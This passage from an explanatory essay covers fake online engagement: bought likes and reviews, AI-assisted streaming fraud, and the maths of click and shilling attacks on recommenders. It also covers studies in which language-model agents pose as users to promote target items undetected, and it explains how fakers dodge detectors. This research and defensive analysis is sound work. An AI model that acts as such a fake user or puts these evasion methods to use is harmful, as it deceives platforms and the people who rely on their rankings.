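The report gives two conflicting figures for TikTok in 2025, 68.13% in its table and 83.13% in its text, which describes TikTok's results as weak. Both are improvements on 2024, but the lower figure would put TikTok ahead of Facebook and VKontakte. Across the six platforms in both rounds, the average share left online fell from 89% to 67% or 69%, depending on which TikTok figure is used.

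VKontakte removed 96% of the fake accounts but left 70% of the fake engagement in place, and Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts without any drop in engagement. A ranking system that counts likes would keep counting most of the fake likes after the accounts were gone. TikTok, by contrast, removed far more engagement than accounts.

The improvement since 2024 is probably partly due to the platforms, but the study can't separate their efforts from the quality of what the sellers delivered, and the team used more sellers than before. Delivery was also slower, with about 76.5% of the order arriving within 72 hours, compared with 96% in 2024. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat slow delivery as a sign of better detection, but sellers might also spread out their deliveries to avoid a conspicuous burst.

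Reporting fakes had little effect. The team reported a sample of the surviving accounts, and no platform removed more than a quarter of them. X removed 2.5%. TikTok deleted the fake engagement on posts that the researchers showed it and left similar engagement on the others, so it was evidently able to remove more than it did. (Platforms also have commercial reasons to act or not to act.)

The report is also inconsistent about what the team got for €252. One passage says it bought the engagement on ordinary posts: 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views. The summary says it paid for a separate test with advertisements, which brought in 206,234 views, 200 likes and 17,442 comments. The second version is more likely, because the report elsewhere prices the advertisements at €130 and the comments on them at €121, a total of €251. If so, the cost of the ordinary engagement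 is uncertain, although the ten cryptocurrency payments came to only about $230.

In the advertising test, the team launched ads from fake accounts and bought only the comments. The platforms showed the ads to people, so the 206,234 views are not fake engagement in the usual sense. Within three days, Instagram let through 340% of the comments the team ordered, X about 25%, YouTube 21%, Facebook less than 1% and TikTok none.

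Comments have traditionally cost more than views or likes. COTSI cites a 2022 NATO round in which €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments, so one comment cost as much as 50 likes. At those prices, a buyer who only wanted to raise a post's ranking would have done better with likes, even under X's tenfold weight for replies, if fake likes and replies survived equally well. But the comments in the 2025 advertising test cost about 0.7 cents each, down from 5 cents in 2022. Instagram's surplus makes the 2025 price look lower than it was, and the report doesn't say how the sellers wrote the comments. Language models may partly explain the drop, since they remove most of the cost of writing.

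The team also tested AI on the buyer's side, using a workflow in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote posts, other software made images and videos, and a scheduling service published everything without human help. Fake engagement reached the AI-made posts faster than the hand-made ones on X and Instagram, but more slowly on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte, so there is no clear sign that platforms treat bought likes on AI content differently.

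### Fake streams and the shared royalty pool

Someone who buys likes is paying for attention, but fake music streams can earn money directly. Streaming services share part of their revenue each month among the owners of the music, broadly in proportion to streams:

royalty = royalty pool × (own streams ÷ all streams)

Suppose a streaming service divides a $1 million royalty pool equally among 250 million streams, so each is worth 0.4 cents. A faker who adds a million streams collects about $3,984. The service still pays out $1 million, so the faker's money comes from other musicians, whereas in click fraud it comes from the advertiser. Each musician loses so little that none is likely to notice.

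Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected royalties on fake streams from 2017 to 2024. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that he ran up to 10,000 automated accounts at a time. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the indictment, the accounts generated about 661,000 streams a day and $1.2 million a year, or half a cent per stream. At that rate, 67 plays a day would cover a $10 monthly subscription.

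A single song with 661,000 plays a day from a small group of accounts would have stood out. Smith therefore needed a very large catalogue, and from 2018 he worked with the head of an AI music company to get one. The indictment mentions tens of thousands of songs, while The Washington Times (2026) cites prosecutors as saying hundreds of thousands. If the plays were spread evenly over 50,000 songs, each would get about 13 a day.

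Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and on October 6 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for closer to four years and that Smith agreed to return $8 million. His lawyers argued that the scheme had no real effect on any artist or songwriter. Prosecutors and music industry groups disagreed, and the royalty formula supports them, because each artist lost little but together they lost everything Smith took from the pool. *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (US Department of Justice, 2026) calls this the department's first criminal case of "super-intelligence assisted" streaming fraud. AI made the songs, which helped to hide the automated accounts' fake listening.

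Anyone can now use AI to produce a music catalogue cheaply. The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days, according to the company's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These tracks account for only 1 to 3% of streams. Deezer found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, and it excludes streams from royalties when it detects manipulation.

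Together these figures suggest that fake plays of AI music make up at most about 2.6% of Deezer's streams. The estimate leaves out fake plays of music by people, because the 85% covers only AI music. It also depends on Deezer's own detection, which can miss fakes that resemble ordinary listening, and Deezer sells its tool for spotting AI music to others. Another service with weaker checks might attract more fake plays.

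### Bought reviews

Reviews affect sales as well as rankings, and a business can gain by posting fake praise of itself or fake criticism of a competitor. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) measured both kinds without deciding whether any particular review was fake, by comparing reviews of the same American hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked through it, so a fake review there cost at least the price of a room.

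A hotel's real quality is the same on both sites, but the sites may attract different travellers, so the researchers also compared hotels with stronger and weaker motives to fake reviews. The owner of one independent hotel keeps all the profit from a better rating, while a company that runs many hotels under a famous brand risks a scandal that would hurt all of them. As expected, independent hotels with small owners had more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia, and hotels close to them had more bad ones. The researchers estimated that such a hotel had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner, and that a hotel next door to one had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had around 120 reviews. Because the estimates are differences between hotels with strong and weak motives, they leave out any faking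 that both groups did equally.

Expedia's rule works because a room is expensive for an outsider, but it would do much less against a seller who can refund the purchase. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and followed about 1,500 of the products. The reviewer bought the product on Amazon, left a five-star review and got the money back through PayPal, sometimes with a small commission. Amazon recorded a genuine purchase and passed the price, minus its fees, on to the seller, so the review cost the seller little more than those fees, the product and any commission.

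Ratings and sales rose while sellers were recruiting reviewers, but the gains disappeared after roughly a month. Amazon deleted about half of these products' reviews, with an average delay of more than 100 days. Most sellers had already benefited by then, so a fake that a platform removes late can be worth almost as much as one it never removes.

Some of the extra sales could have come from the reviewers' own purchases or from advertising at the same time. To separate these effects from that of the reviews, the researchers used a short period when Amazon deleted many more reviews than usual. Sellers who recruited reviewers during that period still got the purchases, but not lasting reviews. Their sales did worse than those of sellers who recruited at other times, which is good evidence that the reviews themselves persuaded people to buy.

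A study by He and colleagues found that after sellers stopped buying reviews, their products' average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, most of all for young products. Bought reviews might be harmless if they mainly helped good new products get noticed, because a product with no reviews has trouble attracting its first customers and a few fakes could work like advertising. But the ratings of good products should hold up once real customers arrive. Deleting fake five-star reviews would by itself raise the one-star share, but the new reviews also got worse, which suggests that many customers had bought something worse than they expected.

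## How fake interactions change what a ranking system learns

A fake click, play or review affects a ranking only if it changes something the system has learned, such as an item's click-through rate or which songs people play together. The number of fakes needed depends mostly on how much genuine data the system has about the same thing.

### Shifting a click-through rate

Suppose an online shop ranks its products by click-through rate. A kettle with 200 clicks in 10,000 impressions has a rate of 2%, and the rival ranked above it has 3%. If someone fakes k impressions and clicks on every one, the kettle's rate rises to (200 + k) ÷ (10,000 + k), which passes 3% when k reaches 104. A newer kettle with 2 clicks in 100 impressions also has a rate of 2%, but it passes 3% after only two fake clicks, which bring it to 4 in 102, or 3.9%.

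In general, an item with n impressions and a rate of p overtakes a rival with a rate of q when

fake clicks > n × (q − p) ÷ (1 − q)

so the number needed grows in proportion to the item's past impressions.

Fake clicks are also harder to notice on new items. A product with a true click rate of 2% gets four or more clicks in its first 102 impressions about 15% of the time by chance, so the new kettle's record looks ordinary. The older kettle would have 304 clicks instead of the roughly 202 expected from its true rate, and a gap that large almost never happens by chance.

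### How a higher rank can outlast the fakes

A higher rank brings real visitors, and their behaviour can undo the effect of the fake clicks. If 2% of them click on the new kettle, its click rate falls back to 3% after 94 more impressions. At these rates, each further fake click would keep it ahead for another 97 impressions. A shop that divides clicks by impressions therefore corrects the error fairly quickly unless the faker keeps clicking.

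This correction can fail if the position itself attracts clicks. Suppose 4% of visitors click on whichever kettle is at the top and 2% on whichever is second, because people often click on what they see first. A kettle that fake clicks push to the top then gets the higher click rate and stays there after the fake clicks stop, unless the shop adjusts for position. A bandit algorithm can add to this advantage by giving the leading kettle most of the impressions. Researchers have designed versions that tolerate a limited number of false rewards.

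A ranking based on totals corrects itself less than one based on rates, because a play count doesn't fall when listeners skip a song. If 500 fake plays put a song on a chart that brings it 100 real plays a day, the song gains 3,000 real plays in a month. Deleting the fake plays then lowers its total by only a seventh. Amazon likewise took a long time to delete bought reviews, which gave real purchases time to build up.

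Fake interactions can also influence genuine ratings. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) cites an experiment in which users shifted their own ratings towards the manipulated predictions that a recommender showed them. Nobody knows whether these users changed their minds or only conformed, but their ratings went into the system either way and could influence the next user.

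### Adding fake users to collaborative filtering

Collaborative filtering learns from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. In the simplest version, a cell contains 1 if the user has played the item and 0 if not. Mathematicians call such a table a matrix. An attacker can't edit other people's rows but can add new ones by opening accounts. If R is the clean matrix and R̃ contains the fake rows, the system learns from the poisoned matrix

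R′ = [R; R̃]

where the semicolon means that the fake rows stand below the real ones. Researchers call this a shilling attack, after the shills who pose as satisfied customers. They often measure its success by the hit rate, which is the share of real users who get the target item among their top K recommendations:

HR@K = real users with the target in their top K ÷ all real users tested

Here is a small example with four songs, in which T is the target.

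| User | A | B | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cem | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dina | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Eli | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fake 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fake 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fake 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ana has played only song A. Among the real users, two people played both A and B, one played both A and C, and nobody played both A and T, so a system that counts shared listeners recommends B to her. With the fake rows included, A and T have three shared listeners, so the system recommends T instead.

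If the system adds up the shared listeners for every song a user has played, Ben, Cem and Dina also get T. The hit rate for a single recommendation (HR@1) then rises from zero to 100% among the four people who hadn't already played T. The fake users chose A because it is popular. If they had played C and T instead, only Dina's recommendation would have changed.

Many systems adjust for popularity so that hits don't appear next to everything. One common formula divides the number of shared listeners by the square root of the product of the two songs' audience sizes. A and T then score 3 ÷ √(7 × 4), or 0.57, and A and B score 2 ÷ √(7 × 2), or 0.53, so the system still recommends T to Ana. With only two fake users, T would tie with B in a simple count of shared listeners, but under this formula T would score 0.47 and B would score 0.58.

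Three fake listeners are enough to put T first only because just two real people played both A and B. If 2,000 people had played both, a system that simply counts shared listeners would need 2,001 fakes to put T first. Getting T into a list of ten recommendations is easier, because T has to beat only the song in tenth place.

### What the early shilling experiments found

Lam and Riedl tested shilling on 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site their research group runs. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users at a time. In the more effective attack, each fake user gave five stars to 22 target films and rated every other film close to its average to resemble real users.

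They attacked two kinds of collaborative filtering. The first, called user-user, looks for up to 20 people who have rated the film and whose tastes resemble Ana's. It then predicts

Ana's rating = Ana's average + weighted average of (each person's rating of the film − that person's own average)

where people more similar to Ana get more weight. Suppose Ana and the fake users all have an average of 3.6 stars. If all 20 of her neighbours are fake, each has rated the target 1.4 stars above average, and the system predicts that Ana will give it 5.0. This can easily happen with an obscure film. Only seven real people had rated one of the 22 targets, so most of the 20 places were open to fakes.

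Adding 100 fake users, equal to 1.3% of the number of real users, raised the target films' average predicted rating by 1.3 stars. On average, a user's top 40 recommendations contained 0.57 of the target films before the attack and about 11.5 afterwards. Lam and Riedl chose 40 because half of all searches for recommendations on MovieLens ended within the first 40 results. The attack more often got films into the top 40 if they had fewer existing ratings.

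The second kind, called item-item, predicts Ana's rating from her own ratings of similar films. Fake users can change which films count as similar, but not the ratings Ana gave them. The same attack raised the average number of target films in a top-40 list only from 0.24 to 0.52. One attempt to push the films down the rankings made them appear more often, which Lam and Riedl could not fully explain.

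The attacks raised the system's average error by at most 0.023 stars, so an operator who watched only that number might have missed a successful attack. The fake users would still have been easy to find, because each had rated more than 3,000 films. Lam and Riedl also looked for real shilling on MovieLens after a long-standing user became convinced that people were shilling new films, but they found no evidence of it.

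Later researchers tried to make fake profiles more effective or more lifelike. In a bandwagon attack, fake users give high ratings to the target and to popular items, much like the three who linked T to A. A segmented attack targets people with a particular taste. Su, Zeng and Chen's *Finding Group Shilling in Recommendation System* described shills working in groups as early as 2005. Other researchers trained neural networks to imitate real profiles, or let a program learn by trial and error from the recommender's responses. In *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that these methods often need real users' records or regular feedback from the system, which outsiders can rarely get.

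### Fake clicks in web search

Search engines can use clicks as evidence that a page is relevant. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) tracked the eye movements of people using a search engine and compared their clicks with relevance judgments. They concluded that clicks are informative but biased, partly because people trust the order in which results appear. Clicks were more reliable as comparisons between results than as absolute judgments of relevance. If someone skips the first four results and clicks on the fifth, a system can infer that the fifth was probably better than each of the four above it. A single fake click on the fifth result would therefore produce four false comparisons.

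Another approach is to correct for position by giving more weight to clicks on results that few people see, which keeps early leaders from staying on top. If only a tenth of visitors look as far as the tenth result, each click there counts as ten. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, point out that such methods usually assume that every clicked page is relevant. A fake click on the tenth result would then also count as ten, unless engineers cap the weights.

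Dou, Song and colleagues (2008), in *Are Click-through Data Adequate for Learning Web Search Rankings?*, tested how much fake clicks damage a ranking program. They took 12,000 queries and 46 days of clicks from a commercial search engine, and trained the program on 10,000 of the queries. When one page had more clicks than another for the same query, the program learned to score it higher, using hundreds of features of the pages and queries. The trained program was more accurate than one trained on human experts' relevance ratings, even when Dou and colleagues judged both against other expert ratings.

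They then faked clicks for randomly chosen queries. For each query, they picked a page that nobody had clicked on and set its click count to 100 million. When half of the training queries had one such page, accuracy fell by only 0.005, from between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program still beat the one trained on expert ratings. Faking clicks on five pages per query did more damage, but the two programs remained comparable if fewer than about 1,500 queries were affected.

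This attack was weaker than its enormous click counts make it look. The program learned only which of two pages had more clicks, so giving a page 100 million clicks had the same effect as giving it one more click than the leading page. The average query had about 58 pages, and a fake leader beat all the others. When half of the queries had one fake leader, fake clicks produced roughly 5% of all the comparisons. Dou and colleagues also chose the pages at random, so the fakes had little in common for the program to learn. Real fakers would promote particular kinds of pages, such as shops that sell the same product, and could teach the program a more consistent error.

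Search engines can't easily avoid the problem by learning only from pairs of pages with large differences in clicks. These comparisons agreed better with the experts, but programs trained only on them ranked pages less accurately. Dou and colleagues suggest that such comparisons are too obvious to teach a program much about difficult cases. Close comparisons are useful for training, but a few fake clicks can reverse them.

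Dou and colleagues measured the ranking's overall quality, not the position of the pages they promoted. A faker usually cares about one page and a few queries, and could succeed without visibly lowering overall quality, as Lam and Riedl's fake users did. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* (2006), Radlinski and Joachims tested their search engine, Osmot, with simulated users because they knew of no way to add realistic noise to real-world click data.

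The American antitrust case against Google showed how much a modern search engine relies on clicks. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, and decided on remedies in September 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes the remedies ruling, which describes user-interaction data as the "raw material" for improving Google's search services. Google trains a system called Navboost on 13 months of queries and clicks from all users worldwide, as much data as Bing would receive in more than 17 years.

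A data set this large dilutes fake clicks. Bing receives about a sixteenth as much data in the same period, so the same number of fake clicks would make up about 16 times as large a share of it. But the share can be much higher than average for rare queries. *Sampling High-Quality Clicks from Noisy Click Data* (Singla and White, 2010) reports that most click data is noisy and sparse, with only one or a few clicks connecting many queries to a page. Two or three fake clicks could outnumber the real ones there, much as they did for the new kettle. Fake clicks that Google fails to filter out may also stay in the data for up to 13 months because of the long training window.

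Real clicks may also be getting scarcer. The remedies ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cites some evidence that people click on ordinary results less when features such as AI Overviews, Google's AI-written summaries, appear above them. If so, each fake click on an ordinary result would make up a larger share of that result's clicks. The ruling does not report how often fake clicks get through Google's filters or how much they change a page's ranking.

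### Shilling with language-model agents

Gu and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to invent people who might like a chosen product. These agents gave the product a top rating, then chose, rated and reviewed other products that suited their invented tastes.

Gu and colleagues ran the tests on a year of Amazon ratings and reviews in three categories. After they removed users and products with fewer than five interactions, 3,441 users remained for books, 2,700 for car products and 880 for pet supplies. They added 5% as many fake users as real ones, or about 172, 135 and 44. They promoted ten randomly chosen products and compared the results with those of older attacks that follow simple rules.

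The agents usually did better than older attacks, but the margin varied. On one recommender that used only ratings, the agents got the target book into the top ten for 18.91% of real users, compared with 18.86% for the older segmented attack. For car products, the agents' hit rate was 6.2%, nearly double the best older result of 3.2%. For pet supplies, the segmented attack had the higher hit rate, at 11.6% against 9.3%. Gu and colleagues give no hit rates for the recommenders before an attack, so these figures show how the agents compare with older attacks but not the total effect.

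Writing reviews helped the agents when the recommender learned from reviews as well as ratings. They could mention the target's features while reviewing other products, which led the system to associate those products with the target. On one such recommender, the hit rate for books was 1.12% when the agents wrote reviews and 0.72% when they only gave ratings. Both rates are far lower than those for the recommender that learned only from ratings, so using reviews did not make the system easy to manipulate overall. Unpopular products and users with little history were more vulnerable, in line with the earlier findings on sparse data.

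Most of these agents acted independently. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a language model coordinates a group of fake users over several rounds, adjusting the campaign according to the recommendations they receive. The researchers tested it on six public datasets, five about films (from MovieLens, Netflix and Douban) and one from Amazon, and compared it with earlier attacks that were allowed the same number of fake users.

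The table shows how many of every 1,000 real users had an unpopular target item in their top ten. All three rows are for the same type of recommender, which represents each user and item as a short list of numbers and compares the lists to predict interest.

| Data | No attack | Random ratings | Gu and colleagues' agents | Nguyen and colleagues' group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 1.8 | 4.1 | 12.7 | 40.0 |
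| Netflix | 0.6 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 18.2 |
| Amazon | 0.4 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 16.1 |

On MovieLens-100K, the coordinated group raised the hit rate from 0.18% to 4%, a 22-fold increase. The best earlier attack reached 1.36%. Even after the strongest attack, 96% of users did not have the target in their top ten. Real users' recommendations were otherwise about as good as before, so an operator monitoring overall accuracy would again see little sign of the attack.

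Coordination may explain less of this lead than the table suggests. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods using the same language model for each. With Claude Opus 4.5, their group of agents reached 41.5 users per 1,000 and Gu and colleagues' agents reached 34.4. With a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 22.4 and 17.8. The group's lead was therefore about a fifth to a quarter, rather than a factor of three. If the conditions were otherwise similar to those in the main comparison, much of the improvement came from better language models.

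Nguyen and colleagues don't state how many fake users the main comparison involved. In another test they increased the number from 0.5% to 3% of the real users, and the hit rate rose steadily. MovieLens-100K has 943 users, so that is about 5 to 28 accounts. The group needed about 24 minutes and tens of thousands of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) to get the target into the top ten. That many tokens would cost little, though the attacker would also have to pay for the accounts.

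### From public data to live platforms

Both teams added their fake users directly to a training data file. On a live platform, each account would first have to pass registration checks, and its activity would have to remain until the system next trained on it. The offline hit rates come from a setting in which no platform was removing accounts or discounting their activity when the final training took place.

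Nguyen and colleagues trained each recommender from scratch twice, first on the clean data and then on the poisoned data. Live systems may update much more often, and real people react to their recommendations. If users ignore the promoted item, its rank may fall, as the new kettle's did. If they click on it, their clicks may keep it ranked high after the fake interactions are gone. An experiment that stops at the top-ten list measures neither response, so it could overstate or understate the lasting effect. Gu and colleagues even had to simulate which products the agents saw, which they did by showing popular ones more often.

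The choice of test data can make an attack look weaker than it is. Gu and colleagues removed products with fewer than five interactions, which are the products a few fake interactions should affect most. Much of the older film data comes from sites where people deliberately rated films, while many current platforms learn from views, skips and watch time. These tests alone don't show whether fake users would be more or less effective with those signals.

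Results for a given percentage of fake users are also hard to apply to larger platforms. One percent of MovieLens-100K's users is about nine accounts, but 1% of a platform with 100 million users is a million. An attacker may need far fewer than a million to promote an obscure song to a small group of listeners, because the number depends on how much genuine data connects that song and its rivals to those listeners. Promoting the song to everyone would be harder.

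An attack with a high hit rate may still be unprofitable. As a rough calculation, suppose a platform has a million users and an attacker adds 10,000 fake accounts, or 1% of that number, and achieves the 4% hit rate from MovieLens-100K. The promoted item then reaches 40,000 people. If 2% of them click on it, it gets 800 clicks, compared with 36 without the attack. At 8 cents for each phone verification, the accounts cost $800, or about $1 per extra click. Ordinary advertising at 10 cents a click would be cheaper unless the item stayed in the recommendations long enough to get about ten times as many clicks, or the attacker reused the accounts for other items.

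## Detecting fake engagement, and how fakers adapt

The estimate of $1 per extra click holds only if all 10,000 fake accounts are still there when the recommender next trains. If the platform discards half of them first, the attacker has to buy about 20,000 to get the same result, which doubles the price. Detection can therefore make faking unprofitable without catching every fake. But stricter detectors discard more genuine engagement, and fakers change their methods when a detector starts to cost them money.

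### What a detector misses and what it wrongly discards

In this made-up example, a site records 10,000 actions, of which 500 (5%) are fake. Its detector catches 90% of the fakes but also wrongly discards 1% of the 9,500 real actions (false positives). The table compares this detector with one that produces as many false positives but catches only half of the fakes.

| | Catches 90% of fakes | Catches 50% of fakes |
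|---|---|---|
| Fake actions left | 50 | 250 |
| Real actions discarded | 95 | 95 |
| Fake share of what is left | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Real share of what is discarded | 17% | 28% |

False positives matter more when fakes are rare. If only 50 of the 10,000 actions were fake, the better detector would catch 45 of them and discard about 100 real ones, so more than two-thirds of the discarded actions would be real. Discarding a real click does little harm, but a site that closed accounts on the same evidence would mostly punish innocent people.

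A low average rate of missed fakes can hide a local problem. Fifty missed fakes spread over thousands of products change almost nothing, but two on a new kettle can be enough to lift it above its rival.

### Click limits and browser checks

The oldest detectors count clicks and discard the extra ones when one address or account clicks on the same ad too often within a certain period. *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report*, Tuzhilin's 2006 review of Google's filters, gives the example of somebody who clicks 100 times in a week on an ad that normally gets four clicks.

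Setting a limit on the time between clicks is harder when valid and invalid clicks have similar timing. A second click a quarter of a second after the first is almost certainly a double-click, which can't make a purchase more likely. Someone who clicks again after ten seconds may have gone back to compare prices. Nobody can say exactly where between those two intervals the second click becomes valid.

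Limits on clicks per address catch lone clickers and simple scripts, such as the readers who clicked on Japanese loan ads dozens of times. They can also catch innocent people, because everyone in an office or on a public network may share one address. Haddadi (2010) notes in *Fighting Online Click-Fraud Using Bluff Ads* that ad networks have to keep updating their lists of suspicious addresses as botnets change. Fakers responded to the limits by spreading their clicks across more addresses. Clickbot.A stopped at 20 clicks per address, and proxy networks now rent out the connections of millions of home devices.

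Other detectors examine the browser or device behind a click. Code on a web page can test whether the browser runs scripts, how large an ad appears and whether the pointer moves. These tests expose programs that only request pages. The size test would also have exposed much of the traffic that Springborn and Barford bought, which loaded many ads too small to see. Another idea was to plant invisible ads that only a bot would click, but Haddadi points out that a bot can easily test whether an ad is visible. Fakers got past many of the other checks by using real browsers on infected computers and replaying recorded mouse movements.

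### Google's filters and the disclosure dilemma

Tuzhilin's review arose from a lawsuit in which advertisers accused Google of charging them for fake clicks. Tuzhilin, a professor at New York University, had to decide whether Google's efforts against invalid clicks were reasonable. To do so, Tuzhilin visited Google three times, interviewed more than a dozen employees, read internal documents and performance charts, and watched staff demonstrate the tools they used to investigate suspicious clicks.

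Google checked ad clicks in stages. It first removed its own test clicks and any records it couldn't read. The remaining clicks went through a series of automatic filters, which had to keep up with the traffic. Slower programs then searched longer stretches of data for complicated patterns and alerted staff, who investigated by hand. In one case these programs caught an attack the filters had missed, which was loosely coordinated across many addresses. When Google caught a publisher cheating, it closed the publisher's account and refunded advertisers for every click on its sites over a certain period, including the valid ones.

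Most of Google's filters were so simple that Tuzhilin at first thought the company had done a poor job. But several simple filters together can catch clicks that any one of them would miss, and most attacks were probably simple too. Tuzhilin guessed that a few common kinds of fraud produced most of the invalid clicks, while rarer and cleverer kinds got through, but Google supplied no data to confirm this.

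Nobody could measure the filters' error rates, because Google didn't know which clicks were really invalid. Tuzhilin had to rely on indirect evidence, though he thought Google could have found out for a sample of clicks, with difficulty. For example, when Google added a new filter, the older ones had already caught 97 to 98% of the clicks it flagged. This could mean that few invalid clicks remained, or that the filters looked for similar kinds of fraud and missed the same ones. Complaints from advertisers had risen sharply since late 2004 while refunds hardly changed, which Tuzhilin took as a sign that the filters worked. But advertisers may also have had trouble making their case for refunds, since Google did not tell them which clicks it had accepted.

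Google also pointed out that advertisers got nearly as many conversions per dollar on its partners' sites as on its own, where fraud was rarer. But Google's pricing automatically reduced the cost of some suspicious clicks. If half of a site's clicks are fake and each click costs half as much, advertisers get the same number of conversions per dollar as they would from real clicks at full price. The figure is therefore better evidence that advertisers got their money's worth than that Google had removed the fake clicks.

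Google earned money from every invalid click it accepted, so Tuzhilin also looked into who set the filters' limits. Engineers set them, with almost no input from the business side. The main exception was the double-click. Google charged for the second click until March 2005, and its managers discussed the loss of revenue, which Tuzhilin calls "noticeable", before they stopped. Tuzhilin could not see why the change had taken so long.

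The review concluded that Google's efforts were reasonable. The company had gone from three basic filters in 2002 to a staffed system that withstood several large attacks in 2005. But Tuzhilin wrote that the evidence for the filters' effectiveness was not strong enough to satisfy a scientist.

Advertisers could not check this themselves, because Google told them how many invalid clicks it had removed each day but not whether it had accepted a particular click. With that information, a faker could have sent clicks with different timings and addresses to their own ad and learned which ones Google accepted. But advertisers who couldn't see the rules couldn't properly dispute their bills, and Google, which kept the rules secret, profited from the clicks it accepted. Tuzhilin calls this dilemma the "Fundamental Problem" of invalid clicks.

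Independent auditors could help only partly. An auditor who works for an advertiser can see what visitors do on the advertiser's site, but not what they searched for and clicked on elsewhere, which Google can see. Outsiders can also buy fakes and check which ones a platform counts, as researchers later did with YouTube views, but this tests only the kinds of fakes they know how to buy.

### Decoy ads and bought likes

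Haddadi proposed using bluff ads to test whether a clicker pays attention to what an ad is about. A bluff ad is either aimed at a particular group but has text that is irrelevant to them, or has specialized text but is shown to people at random. A real person will usually ignore it, but a bot that clicks on every ad it receives will click on it. The ad network can flag visitors who click on bluff ads unusually often compared with other ads. The network doesn't charge for bluff ads, so it gives up some advertising space to run them.

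Haddadi tested the idea for three weeks on Google's search pages, with ads aimed at British women looking up travel to Asia. The ordinary ad got 2 clicks in 264 views, and a bluff ad about internet routing got none in 140. That is too little data to show a difference, because a bluff ad with the same click rate as the ordinary ad would still have had about a one-in-three chance of getting no clicks. Haddadi also avoided sites where bots were likely, so the test can't show whether bots would have clicked. Haddadi acknowledges that a bot could learn to recognize irrelevant ads by looking up words, and a language-model agent could do it just by reading them.

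Researchers can also buy fake engagement and study what they receive. In *Paying for Likes?*, De Cristofaro, Friedman and colleagues (2014) set up 13 empty Facebook pages as traps, or honeypots, each with a request not to like it. They promoted five of the pages through Facebook's own ads and ordered likes for the other eight from four sellers, known as like farms. Two of the orders brought nothing. Together the pages received 6,222 likes, 4,453 of them from like farms, according to the follow-up study *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017).

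Three of the farms delivered their likes in bursts, often within two hours. Half of their accounts had each liked more than about 1,200 pages, compared with a median of 34 for a random sample of Facebook users. The fourth farm, BoostLikes, charged the most, at $190 for 1,000 American likes. It delivered 621 likes steadily over 15 days, from accounts with a median of 850 friends and only 63 liked pages. A month later, Facebook had terminated one BoostLikes account and 73 accounts from the other farms. The more expensive likes were apparently safer, although the other farms had lost only about 2% of their accounts.

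The accounts that came through Facebook's own ads looked odd too, with medians of 600 to 1,000 liked pages. De Cristofaro and colleagues suggest that fake accounts click on ads and like other pages to seem normal, but they found no direct evidence that these accounts belonged to like farms. The advertised pages asked people not to like them, so those who did were hardly typical of the people who respond to Facebook ads.

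Honeypots give researchers a set of actions that are almost certainly fake, which Google lacked. Engineers can use these to train a classifier, software that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. But Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues point out in *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks* that a classifier can't detect attacks that the operator missed when labelling the examples. A classifier trained only on the three hasty farms could easily have missed BoostLikes.

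### Finding accounts that act together

A seller of likes has to reuse the same accounts for many customers to make money, and this leaves a pattern even if each account looks ordinary. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system at Facebook that uses only which account liked which page and when. It searches for groups of accounts that liked the same pages at about the same times. A group can like one page in January and another in July, as long as its members like each page within a short time of each other.

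Suppose the system flags any 20 accounts that have all liked the same five pages, with the likes on each page falling within a single week. These are example limits, because Facebook keeps the real ones secret. A seller with 1,000 accounts and 100 customers could otherwise deliver 100,000 likes at once. To avoid being flagged under this rule, all 1,000 accounts can like the first four pages, but only 19 can like each of the other 96, for a total of 5,824 likes. Each of those 96 pages can then gain fewer than about three more likes a day.

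This calculation assumes that the seller serves one customer after another with as many accounts as possible. A cleverer schedule could deliver more, but Beutel and colleagues could not work out how many more because that depends on a mathematical problem that was unsolved at the time.

In February 2013, Facebook staff inspected 22 of the groups flagged by CopyCatch and found that the likes in all of them were fraudulent. Malicious browser extensions had produced the likes in 13 groups and fake accounts in only five, so most of the groups probably consisted of real people's accounts, which stricter checks on new accounts would not have stopped. The inspection suggests that CopyCatch rarely flagged innocent groups, but it didn't measure how many fake likes the system missed.

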